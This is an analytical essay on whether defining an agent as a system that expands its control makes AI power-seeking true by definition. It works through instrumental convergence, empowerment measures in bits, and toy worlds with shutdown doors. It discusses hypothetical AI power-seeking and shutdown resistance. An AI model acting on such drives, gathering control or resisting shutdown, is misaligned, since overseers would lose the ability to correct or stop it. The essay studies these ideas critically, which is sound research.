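# Does defining agency as control make power-seeking true by definition?

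## The claim and the terms it depends on

Power-seeking, in research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), means choosing actions because they increase or preserve one's ability to affect outcomes. Much of the worry about catastrophic risk from advanced AI rests on the expectation that capable systems will behave in this way whether or not anyone designs them to. The usual case for that expectation is that power is useful for almost any purpose. There is also a much shorter case, which starts from the meaning of the word "agent". Some formal models pick out agents by the control they have over the future and leave goals and preferences aside. On the strongest version of that idea, the conclusion takes three lines:

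1. An agent is a system that expands its control over reachable states.
2. Gaining control over reachable states is gaining power.
3. So every agent seeks power.

A state here is a full description, within some model, of how things stand at one moment. A system's reachable states are those it can bring about from its current state within a given number of steps. A robot has more reachable states in an unlocked room than in a locked one.

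We can get from line 1 to line 3 without examining any machines, yet line 3 sounds like an alarming fact about them. It may be a discovery about a large class of systems, including ones nobody has built yet. It may instead be certain only because of how people use words, as it is certain that every widow has lost a spouse. The question is which of these it is, or whether it is something else.

Line 1 resembles claims in published work. In *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), which applies active inference, a theory of the brain, to social life, agents select actions that maximize their control over future states of their environment. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states,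 and that food and other rewards are only means to that goal. They offer this as a theory of why animals and people move about and explore, which could turn out to be wrong, whereas line 1 uses nearly the same words as a definition.

Other control-based accounts, which define an agent by its influence over future states, require less than expansion. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) requires that a system's available choices make a measurable difference to the world outside it, but not that anything grow. Philosophers mostly define agency in other terms. On the standard conception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for reasons. Anyone who adopts line 1 is therefore stipulating a meaning for "agent" rather than reporting the one it already has.

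### Instrumental convergence

Line 3 seems to make the thesis of instrumental convergence trivial. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, and so would tend to pursue them. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone does this for its own sake, but a person who wants to raise a family and a person who wants to sail round the world both file, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of either plan.

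The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had set out the underlying idea four years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word unhelpful because it suggests a felt urge like those that move people, whereas people do things such as filing taxes without having a drive to do them.

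Omohundro (2009) also begins with a definition. *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation of the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal is and however the system works inside. Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would try to improve itself and acquire space, time, energy and matter unless its designers were very careful, because having more of these helps with almost any goal. The definition does not mention power, so the argument that such a system would seek power needs this further premise about resources, which depends on what the physical world is like.

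Bostrom states the thesis in two parts. The first is that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of realizing its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. From this he inferred the second part, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Later critics have disputed that inference.

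The convergence thesis is striking when paired with what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Goals that strange could make its behavior hard to predict, and Bostrom proposed convergence as a way to predict some of that behavior without knowing the goals.

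The word "power" became central only later. As Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, it plays little explicit role in Omohundro's paper or in Bostrom's, but it covers most of what they list. An agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue its goals, while resources, information and better cognition all add to the power of one that does. Tarsney also quotes Joseph Carlsmith, whose reports on AI risk did much to make power central to the debate, as writing that power is "almost by definition" extremely useful for accomplishing objectives. The suspicion that the conclusion is partly true by definition therefore applies to the standard argument too, though there it concerns the word "power", whereas in the three-line argument it mainly concerns "agent".

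Omohundro and Bostrom made claims about almost all systems, or about many agents, and both allowed exceptions. Line 3 uses the word "every" and allows none. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or develop new technology would only delay the milk. This system would be a counterexample to line 3 unless it somehow expands its control or isn't an agent.

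### Agents that maximize utility

A utility-based account is the usual way to make the reasoning behind instrumental convergence exact. On this account, an agent chooses what maximizes the expected value of a utility function over outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected value of a choice is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent makes that choice. Tarsney treats this account as an assumption about what instrumental rationality requires. The assumption doesn't limit an agent's final goals, because a utility function can rank outcomes in any order.

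Mathematicians and computer scientists often work with a simple version called a Markov decision process. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses it to study power. It has these parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
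- a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number.

A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Starting from state $s_0$, a system that maximizes reward picks its actions so as to make the expected value of

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

as large as possible. This discounted sum plays the part of the utility function, and an outcome is the whole sequence of states.

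Suppose a cleaning robot can be in the hall, the kitchen or a cupboard. In each step, it can stay where it is, move between the hall and the kitchen, or go from the hall into the cupboard, where the door locks behind it permanently. From the hall, it can reach all three states in one step. From the kitchen, it can reach two states in one step and all three in two. From the cupboard, it can reach only the cupboard, however many steps it takes.

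Suppose the cupboard has a reward of 1 and the other rooms have 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The best plan from the hall is to go straight into the cupboard and stay, which is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$. Any plan that never enters the cupboard is worth 0. If the reward is in the kitchen instead, the best plan is to go straight there and stay, which is also worth 9 but leaves every room within reach.

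Both robots maximize expected utility perfectly, so both are agents on the utility-based account, although one has locked itself in a cupboard. By the standard of line 1, that robot is not behaving as an agent, because it has given up nearly all the control it had. Whether a maximizer keeps its options open depends on the particular rewards and the layout of the rooms, and nothing in the list of states, actions, transitions and rewards guarantees that it will. Someone would have to work out how many of the possible reward functions would send a robot into the cupboard.

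Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, uses the example of aeroplane passengers. They have generally bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere and expected a ticket to get them there. It doesn't follow that they have a special drive to buy tickets, or that nobody could design an organism that flies without one. On the utility-based account, seeking power is likewise a means to something else, whereas Line 1 makes it part of being an agent, as if buying a ticket were part of being a passenger.

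### Analytic claims, theorems and empirical claims

An analytic claim is true because of what its words mean. Gallow gives an example from this debate. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then having more power would be instrumentally valuable, whatever those ends are. Gallow accepts this claim but finds it uninteresting for the same reason that it is easy to establish. Gallow points out that birthday candles are instrumentally valuable in the same sense, provided they cost nothing, yet nobody expects superintelligent machines to wield them.

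A theorem holds given its premises. The expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents to mathematicians new to the field, concerns preferences between lotteries, that is, between probability distributions over outcomes. It has four premises:

- the agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness);
- its preferences do not run in a circle (transitivity);
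- small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse them (continuity);
- mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was (independence).

Given these assumptions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This result is far from obvious and takes work to prove.

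Omohundro's talk describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. The theorem does not cover circular preferences, so such a person would not refute it. No proof can settle whether a given machine's preferences satisfy the theorem's four premises.

An empirical claim depends on how the world is, and observation could count against it. For example, Levine reports that AI systems' time horizon has grown, but measurements could have shown no growth. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it, at which the system still succeeds about half the time. On software tasks, it rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026, doubling roughly every seven months over the whole period and faster recently.

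"Agents seek power" could express a claim of any of these kinds, and it is not always easy to tell which one a writer means. Arbital's article treats instrumental convergence as a logical property of the space of possible agent designs and denies that it predicts what will happen in any particular laboratory. Bostrom wanted to use it to make predictions. Carlsmith's use of "almost" leaves open which kind of claim he is making.

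Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post criticizing Omohundro on a Utrecht University site, uses a definition to argue the opposite. It argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space for which its programmers defined them, so it is "impossible by definition" for the program to pursue those goals by acting on the world outside the game. If definitions alone could settle how machines will behave, we would have as much reason to accept this one as line 1, and the two give opposite answers.

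Someone who stipulates that "agent" will mean a system that expands its control has decided how to use a word. The decision is useful if the systems it groups together turn out to have other important things in common, and useless if they have little else in common or if it leaves out the systems people were worried about. Observation can show whether a particular system fits the definition, but it can't refute the definition. The robot in the cupboard, which gave its control away, is therefore not a counterexample, because the person who made the definition can reply that the robot is not an agent in the intended sense.

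The answer matters most for shutdown resistance, which is behaviour that prevents or delays a system's own shutdown. If agents seek power only by definition, a warning that real AI systems will resist shutdown needs support beyond the definition. The answer also matters to anyone trying to build a corrigible system, one disposed to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. If line 1 is the right way to think about agents, such a system may have to be something other than an agent, whereas on a utility-based account it might be an agent with a suitable utility function.

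## Three ways of defining an agent by its control over states

According to line 1 of the three-line argument, an agent is a system that expands its control over reachable states. Having control and acting to get more of it are different things, though, and line 1 leaves out what people mostly do with control, which is to use it for something. Keeping these apart gives three control-based definitions:

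- the possession definition: an agent is a system that has some control over future states;
- the steering definition: an agent is a system that uses its control to bring about particular states;
- the expansion definition: an agent is a system that acts to increase its control over reachable states.

Money is a rough comparison. Savings give a person many options. One person might give up those options to buy a house, while another might invest the savings in the hope of having more options later. Both have had money, but that alone doesn't imply that both want more.

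Of the three definitions, only expansion makes power-seeking part of agency. A system can have control without using it, or use it to reach a state where it has none left. Steering implies possession, because a system needs control to steer, but neither implies expansion. With a measure of control, we can check this numerically.

### Control measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure called empowerment. They treat the world as a communication channel, with an agent's actions as the input and its later observations as the output. If the agent can do a hundred different things but always observes the same result, it sends no information and has no control. If it can reliably bring about either of two results that it can tell apart, it can send itself one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

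Let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $S$ the state of the world $n$ steps later. (The original version uses the reading of the agent's sensor instead of the state.) The way the world works fixes $p(s \mid a)$, the probability of ending in state $s$ after the action sequence $a$. If the agent picks its sequences with probabilities $p(a)$, the mutual information between actions and later states is

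$$I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s\mid a')}$$

The fraction compares how likely $s$ is after one particular sequence with how likely it is overall. If the actions make no difference, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0.

Mutual information depends on how the agent happens to choose. A system that always presses the same button transmits nothing, even if it has a hundred working buttons. To capture what a system could do, Klyubin and colleagues take the maximum over all possible ways of choosing:

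$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel. It measures potential, so a system can have a high capacity while doing nothing. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that even an agent that seeks empowerment does not choose its actions from the distribution $p(a)$ that gives the maximum. It uses that distribution only to calculate how it could affect the world.

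In a deterministic world, where each action sequence leads to exactly one state, the formula becomes much simpler. Salge and colleagues start from another way of writing mutual information:

$$I(A;S)=H(S)-H(S\mid A)$$

$H(S)$ is the entropy of the later state, that is, how uncertain it is, in bits. $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. In a deterministic world the actions settle the state, so no uncertainty remains and the second term is 0. The problem is then to make $H(S)$ as large as possible. Entropy is largest when all the possible states are equally likely, and the agent could make them so by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and using these sequences equally often. With $N$ equally likely states the entropy is $\log_2 N$, so

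$$\mathfrak{E}=\log_2 N$$

where $N$ is the number of different states in which the agent could be after $n$ steps. Klyubin and colleagues worked this out for an agent on an endless square grid that can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. It can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, which gives about 2.32 and 3.70 bits.

Counting reachable states is not enough to measure control when actions have noisy effects. A machine might have two buttons, each meant to bring about a different state. If the buttons always work, the user has 1 bit of control. If each button brings about the wrong state one time in ten, control falls to about 0.53 bits, and if each is wrong half the time, it falls to 0. The user can still reach both states in either case.

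### A world with three doors

Suppose a robot is in a room with three doors and has to go through one of them in its first step. In its second step it picks one of the end states behind that door, and that choice is permanent. The shutdown door leads to one end state, in which the robot is off. The left door leads to two end states and the right door leads to four. Nothing in this world is random.

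| Where the robot is | End states within reach | Control |
|---|---|---|
| In the first room | 7 | $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits |
| Behind the shutdown door | 1 | 0 bits |
| Behind the left door | 2 | 1 bit |
| Behind the right door | 4 | 2 bits |
| In any end state | 1 | 0 bits |

To transmit the full 2.81 bits, the robot would have to pick each of the seven end states equally often. It would then go through the shutdown door with probability 1/7, the left door with probability 2/7 and the right door with probability 4/7. About 1.38 of the 2.81 bits come from the choice of door, and the other 1.43 come, on average, from the choice of end state behind that door.

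Going through any door reduces the robot's control, by 2.81 bits for the shutdown door, 1.81 for the left and 0.81 for the right. No available action increases control, so this world has no agents if we take the expansion definition literally. This result assumes that we count two steps ahead, and a different horizon can change it. To apply the definition here, we have to read "increase" as "lose least". Under that reading, only a robot that goes right qualifies as an agent, and one step later it has no control either.

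Under the possession definition, the robot is an agent as long as it is in the first room, even if it chooses what to do by tossing a coin. Under the steering definition, whether it is an agent depends on whether it is aiming at anything. If it is aiming at one of the two end states on the left, it steers perfectly by going left and then picking that state, even though its control falls from 2.81 bits to 1 and then to 0. A robot that aims to be switched off and goes through the shutdown door steers equally well.

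The cleaning robot that locked itself in a cupboard is a similar case. Its control fell from $\log_2 3$ (about 1.58) bits in the hall to 0 bits in the cupboard, and it was an agent by the possession and steering definitions when it set off.

### Having control

Tsiokos's account uses the possession definition. It defines agency by feasible empowerment. Every action uses resources, and feasible empowerment is empowerment calculated only over the action sequences a system can complete with the resources it has at the start. A system has agency if its feasible empowerment is above zero, meaning that at least two of these sequences lead to measurably different futures in the world outside it.

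Tsiokos reserves the word "agent" for a system that meets two further conditions. The system must be able to keep itself within a set of safe states, and a coarse description of it must stay stable while its small parts change. In the simulations, a system moves around a ring, suffers damage and can repair itself. When Tsiokos removed the repair action, no state remained from which the system was guaranteed to stay safe, so it did not count as an agent.

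The stability condition is the closest the account comes to giving agents a drive. The safety condition requires only that a safe course of action exists, but Tsiokos checks the stability condition on a system that follows a particular policy, such as repairing damage whenever it can. A system may therefore have to look after itself to pass, but it doesn't have to gain anything. In another simulation, Tsiokos raised the system's skill in two stages, so that its movements went wrong less often, and its median control rose from 0.73 bits to 1.00 and then 1.34. This increase came from Tsiokos changing a setting, not from anything the system did.

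This definition is undemanding enough that it could count too many systems as agents, so Tsiokos ran two checks for false positives. The first used a system that changes over time but has only one available action. Its empowerment was 0 bits at every horizon tested, which means change alone doesn't count as agency. The second used a system whose next state depends on an outside schedule, like a lamp on a timer. The calculation gives 1 bit of control if a modeller mistakes the schedule for the system's own choice, and 0 bits if the modeller treats it as part of the surroundings. The calculation can't reveal this mistake because the modeller specifies the system's actions beforehand. Tsiokos acknowledges that the account assumes a boundary between a system and its surroundings and offers no way to discover it.

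Tsiokos also says explicitly that "Empowerment is not a goal theory". A system with a lot of control can have no goal, and a system that pursues a single goal through a narrow set of actions can have very little control. We can't infer from the number of bits whether a system is trying to do anything, let alone trying to get more bits.

David Abel also treats empowerment as a basic property of agents. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) reports a talk in which he proposed two elemental properties, empowerment and plasticity, to play the role for agents that mass and energy play for inanimate matter. Plasticity is influence in the opposite direction from empowerment, from what an agent observes to what it does. Abel proved that no agent can have the maximum of both, so an agent that pushed its empowerment to the limit would have to give up some of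 its capacity to respond to the world. If he is right that both properties are part of what an agent is, it is odd to single out the growth of empowerment as the mark of agency.

### Using control to reach a target

The steering definition adds a target. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) precisely describes a system that steers toward a target, though it presents this as a planning method, not a definition of agency. In its example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend. On the way, it must fetch a key to open a mountain pass and drink often enough to stay alive.

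For each goal they calculate $\kappa(x)$, the highest probability of completing the goal from state $x$ without breaking a constraint first. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\kappa(x)=\max_a\Big[g\,c+(1-g)\,c\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,\kappa(x')\Big]$$

Here $g$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ completes the goal, and $c$ is the probability that it breaks no constraint. The system either succeeds now or continues from the next state $x'$ with whatever chance of success it has there. If several actions are equally good, it takes the one that reaches the goal soonest.

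This formula doesn't measure what the system can do after it succeeds. A goal inside the cupboard can have a $\kappa$ of 1, and so can a goal in the kitchen. The honey badger looks for water and a key because the friend is on the far side of the mountain. Both give it more control for a while, but the key would be useless to it if the friend lived next door.

The conflict between steering and expansion also arises in practice. Salge and colleagues warn engineers that an algorithm that maximizes empowerment will not seek a state its users want if that state offers little control. They consider this a clear reason not to use such an algorithm for those tasks, which they leave to ordinary goal-directed methods.

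Active inference, the theory of the brain behind *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, is harder to classify. It describes steering, because the agent starts from the observations it prefers, such as those that go with a healthy body temperature, and reasons backward to the actions most likely to produce them (Kiefer 2025, *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*). Kiefer also shows that removing the preferences from the formula leaves a drive to gain information, which is closely related to maximizing empowerment. Writers on active inference can therefore describe the same agents as keeping to a narrow range of states or as maximizing their control, depending on which part of the formula they have in mind.

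### Seeking more control

The researchers who invented empowerment did not define an agent as something that pursues it. Klyubin and colleagues summed up their proposal as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", which is advice that applies only when nothing else is at stake. Salge and colleagues illustrate it with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open at the moment. They then hypothesize that evolution has produced organisms which, in the absence of specific goals, behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment, though they add that the work so far is not conclusive. This can be an open question only if empowerment is defined without reference to wanting it.

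Much the same is true of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum post that uses empowerment to explain human curiosity and the drives for power, knowledge and status. The post makes a claim about what people value, and the "almost" in its title allows for other values.

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) comes closer to the expansion definition. It describes a "self-preserving agent" with internal needs, such as energy, that can end up in a permanent dead state if it fails to meet them. The agent has no reward signal. It uses a "valence function" to measure how much each plan would change its empowerment, and it pursues the goals with the largest gain. In the three-door world, if we measure control as in the table, the valences are −2.81 for the shutdown door, −1.81 for the left and −0.81 for the right. All three are losses, so the agent would go right, where the loss is smallest.

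The self-preserving agent combines steering and expansion. It uses expansion only to choose a goal, then steers toward that goal in the way that Ringstrom and Schrater later set out. If we replaced the valence function with a list of tasks and kept the rest of the machinery, the system would still plan, act and reach its targets. Ringstrom presents the design as proof that a flexible, self-preserving system without rewards is possible, which is a claim about one kind of agent. The workshop abstract *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization* concerns open-ended agency in particular, though its title sounds like a definition. It argues only that empowerment "might be particularly powerful" for generating the goals of agents that keep learning throughout their lives.

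An outright definition appears in Kapelko (2026), *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*. For Kapelko an agent is a continuous representation of accumulated experience that sustains itself through a balance between curiosity and empowerment. Agency arises in a system that minimizes

$$\alpha L_{\text{Curiosity}}+\beta L_{\text{Empowerment}}+\gamma L_{\text{Mesa}}$$

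where the last term covers any separate goals that parts of the system have picked up in training. Kapelko then goes through a list of the goals usually cited for instrumental convergence and finds that curiosity or empowerment can account for each of them. Freedom from interference and the acquisition of resources come under empowerment, for instance, and self-preservation comes under both.

Kapelko describes this agreement as empirical, but it involves no observation of any system. Anyone who makes the pursuit of control part of being an agent will find that agents acquire resources. This is the three-line argument in a more technical form. The formula also has a sign problem. Kapelko sets $L_{\text{Empowerment}}$ equal to empowerment itself, so a system that minimized the sum with a positive $\beta$ would try to have as little control as possible. The accompanying text makes clear that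 Kapelko means the opposite. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds" and may not be the only one.

The theory of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, which they call the maximum occupancy principle, looks like another case of expansion, but what it maximizes is not quite control. In their model an agent in state $s$ chooses its policy to maximize the expected value of

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big[\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big]$$

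The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how varied the resulting states are. This formula rewards an agent for the variety it actually produces, whereas empowerment measures the variety it could produce. When $\beta$ is positive, the formula also rewards outcomes the agent can't predict. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a building with one room where the agent was moved at random, regardless of its actions. As they increased $\beta$, agents became more attracted to that room, where they had almost no control, although agents that looked far enough ahead learned to avoid it.

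Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran agents that maximize empowerment in similar surroundings, and these behaved very differently from agents that try to do the most things. The empowerment-maximizing agents went to a spot with many options, such as the middle of a room, and stayed there, leaving only to get food when they ran low on energy.

In the three-door world, a robot that maximizes empowerment always goes right. The formula that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive for the best policy instead gives each door a weight of $k^{\gamma}$, where $k$ is the number of end states behind it and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that follows this policy goes right about 55% of the time, left about 29% and through the shutdown door about 16%, so it sometimes switches itself off for the sake of variety. It would hardly ever do so if the right door led to a room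 where it could go on choosing among four actions forever. It would then be 262,144 times as likely to choose that door as the shutdown door.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define a "MOP agent" as one that follows their maximum occupancy principle, but they do not define "agent" in general. The closest they come is a remark that they conceive of rational agents as maximizing occupancy. Even so, the principle can be tested. For example, it implies that an animal's behaviour should stay variable after it has finished learning, whereas theories of reward maximization imply that the variability should disappear.

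In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer describe a force that pushes a system toward states from which many different futures remain open. This force increases causal path entropy, which Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) explains as a count of the arrangements a system might pass through as it heads into its various futures. In their simulations, simple objects under this force behaved in ways that resembled tool use and social cooperation. A cart kept a rod balanced upright, because letting it fall would have closed off most of the cart's possible futures.

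In Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, Wissner-Gross defines intelligence, rather than agency, as the "physical process of trying to capture as many future histories as possible". The simulations don't show whether real agents do this because, as Ball (2013) notes, the researchers imposed the force on the particles, and there was no real reason why the particles should obey it. The researchers suggested that natural selection might favour objects that behave this way.

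A more ambitious possibility is that the tendency to expand control follows from the laws of physics. In 2013, Salge and colleagues wrote that if someone could derive from first principles that physical systems produce entropy as fast as they can, the work of Wissner-Gross and Freer would show how a primitive form of empowerment-seeking could emerge from physics. Attempts at such a derivation had so far failed. If one had succeeded, the tendency would have been a consequence of physical law, and no one would have needed to include it in a definition.

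Of these writers, only Kapelko makes the pursuit of control part of the definition of "agent." The others describe a motive that some agents may have, or that a designer could give them.

### How this differs from maximizing utility

The possession definition and the utility-based account can classify the same system differently. The robot in the locked cupboard is still an agent on the utility-based account, but it is no longer one by the possession definition because it has 0 bits of control. A robot that picks doors at random has control but doesn't maximize anything, unless we say that it is indifferent between all outcomes.

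Steering fits the utility-based account easily. The probability of reaching a target is the expected value of a utility function that assigns 1 to success and 0 to everything else, so Ringstrom and Schrater's honey badger maximizes expected utility whenever it pursues a goal. They object to reward functions, which add many small rewards into a single total. They argue that the total doesn't show which events the agent expects to cause.

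The expansion definition also seems to fit the utility-based account. Empowerment assigns a number to every state, and Klyubin and colleagues call it a utility function. On this reading, an expanding agent is a utility maximizer that values only its own control. The expansion definition thus specifies what an agent wants, which the utility-based account leaves open.

Some people reject this reading. In a forum discussion of Ringstrom's 2022 paper, also called *Reward is not necessary*, one participant said the paper refutes the idea that agency tends, in the limit, toward maximizing expected utility. Another replied that reward and utility are different concepts, and that an agent can maximize utility without reward. The response was that adding up an agent's empowerment over its lifetime doesn't give a sensible quantity of information that could be called its utility. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues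 make the related technical point that the mutual information for a whole path is not the sum of the mutual information at each step.

Both points seem right, but they don't rule out the utility function. The numbers it gives to sequences of states needn't measure information or be sums. We can score each sequence in the three-door world by the control the robot has after its first step, and a robot that maximizes this score goes right every time. The participant who denied that such agents maximize utility also warned that they could still converge on the usual instrumental goals.

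In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) try to connect the two accounts from the other direction, starting with an agent defined by utility. That agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by how well it fits the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI is a version that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through all plans. They argue that Self-AIXI, in learning to maximize reward, also comes to maximize a form of empowerment. If so, an agent defined by utility would seek control for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings.

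Their argument uses variational empowerment, an approximation that is easier to compute than the real thing. They show that

$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{empowerment}-\text{gap}$$

where the gap measures how far Self-AIXI's current policy is from the best one. (In full, it is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) As Self-AIXI learns, its policy approaches the best one and the gap shrinks to 0. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment has then reached its maximum.

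The approximation has caught up with the true value, which can be any number, including 0. If a learner's only reward lay behind the shutdown door, it would learn to go there, and the gap would close at around 0 bits of control. The stronger conclusion also requires the agent to move toward states where it has more control. Hayashi and Takahashi say that maximizing reward often requires such states, but they don't prove it. People who regard power as merely a means would also say that it often does.

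They do describe a case that would separate the two motives. An agent can go to a region with many possible actions or to one with few, and both give the same short-term reward. An agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, whereas one that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more actions. But their own results limit how far such a preference could go in Self-AIXI. They show that, given unlimited computing power and an environment that is among those the agent considers from the start, Self-AIXI performs as well as AIXI in the long run and the extra term does not change which policy is best. A fully trained Self-AIXI will therefore give up almost all its possible actions if doing so earns the most reward.

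## What the definition proves and what must be added to predict behaviour

Line 1 of the three-line argument defines "agent", so each of the three definitions gives a different argument. An argument is valid if there is no possible case in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. One such case is enough to show that it is invalid.

### Which version is valid

In the three-door world, a robot that aims to be off is an agent under both the possession definition and the steering definition, yet it goes through the shutdown door and gives up all its control. Line 3, that every agent seeks power, is therefore false under both definitions. The possession definition implies only that every agent has some power, and the steering definition implies only that every agent uses some.

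The steering definition implies that an agent seeks more control only if we add that more control would help the agent reach its target and that it acts for that reason. Both are true of the honey badger that needs a key to cross the mountain, but neither is part of the definition. Assuming both for agents in general would mean assuming instrumental convergence.

With the expansion definition, the argument is valid only if "acts to increase its control" means "acts in order to increase its control", because whether a system seeks power depends on why it chooses its actions. Someone who learns French in order to read Proust can afterwards get help in any French town. Learning French has increased their control, but that was not why they learned it. On the "in order to" reading, line 1 already contains everything in line 3 except the word "power", which line 2 supplies by equating gaining control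 with gaining power.

### Whether a given machine is an agent

Calling a program an agent does not show that it seeks power, because the word has other meanings and line 3 concerns only systems that act in order to increase their control. Suppose a company sells a program that books travel, and calls it an AI agent because it can carry out long tasks without supervision. A customer who concludes that the program seeks power because every agent does has used "agent" in two senses. Somebody has to study the program to find out whether it acts in order to increase its control, and if the study shows that it does, calling it an agent adds nothing to that finding.

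The definition settles whether agents seek power, but it leaves us just as uncertain about whether a particular machine will, because we now have to ask whether that machine is an agent.

Even on a less demanding idea of agency, that question is hard. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether future AI systems will be agentic planners, which use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks plausibly require this, but warns against inferring how a machine must do a task from how people do it. For example, programs at the time could write complex code and play the computer game StarCraft, and it was unclear whether they used the high-level planning one might have expected those tasks to require.

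It can also be unclear which thing is the agent. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that the first predicts will raise them. Others predict whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and break it into tasks. None of these systems has to be trying to raise earnings, but together they form a system that plans to do so. Under the expansion definition, even the combined system is an agent only if it also acts in order to gain control, which the description doesn't imply.

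### What happens to instrumental convergence

If we adopt the expansion definition anyway, "agents tend to seek power" follows immediately. This doesn't make Omohundro and Bostrom's thesis true by definition, because their thesis was also about why agents would seek power, and the definition gives a different reason.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin gives an extreme example of a means that suits every end, a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. A gardener and a burglar would both have a reason to press it. In Sharadin's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, physical resources are a little like the button. The argument is that an agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of them if, and only if, doing so promotes one of its goals. Doing so promotes almost any goals a superintelligent agent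 might have, so almost any such agent has a reason to do it. The claim that resources promote almost any goal is open to dispute, and Sharadin argues that two accounts of promotion from the philosophical literature fail to support it.

Under the expansion definition we hardly need that claim. Control is one of every agent's aims, and resources usually bring control, so every agent usually has a reason to acquire resources. Similarly, all stamp collectors have a reason to acquire stamps, but nobody would call this convergence, because they start with the same goal.

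The two explanations also lead to different predictions. Suppose Gallow's milk-delivering agent passes an open cupboard full of keys. If it wants control only as a means, it will walk past, because stopping would delay the milk. If it also wants control for its own sake, it may well stop.

On a weaker reading, the definition leaves open why an agent wants control. A system that gathers control purely as a means to something else still acts to increase it, and so counts as an agent. "Agents seek power" remains true by definition, but Bostrom's thesis can be restated roughly as "most systems that pursue goals, whatever the goals, are agents", which is just as hard to establish as the original.

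Bostrom's orthogonality thesis needs similar rewording. A superintelligent machine that only wanted to count grains of sand, and had no use for more control, would not be an agent under the expansion definition. It might still be possible to build such a machine, and it would be just as intelligent whether or not we called it an agent.

The definition therefore does not make instrumental convergence trivial on either reading. It either replaces the thesis with a claim about a different motive or renames the thesis without proving it.

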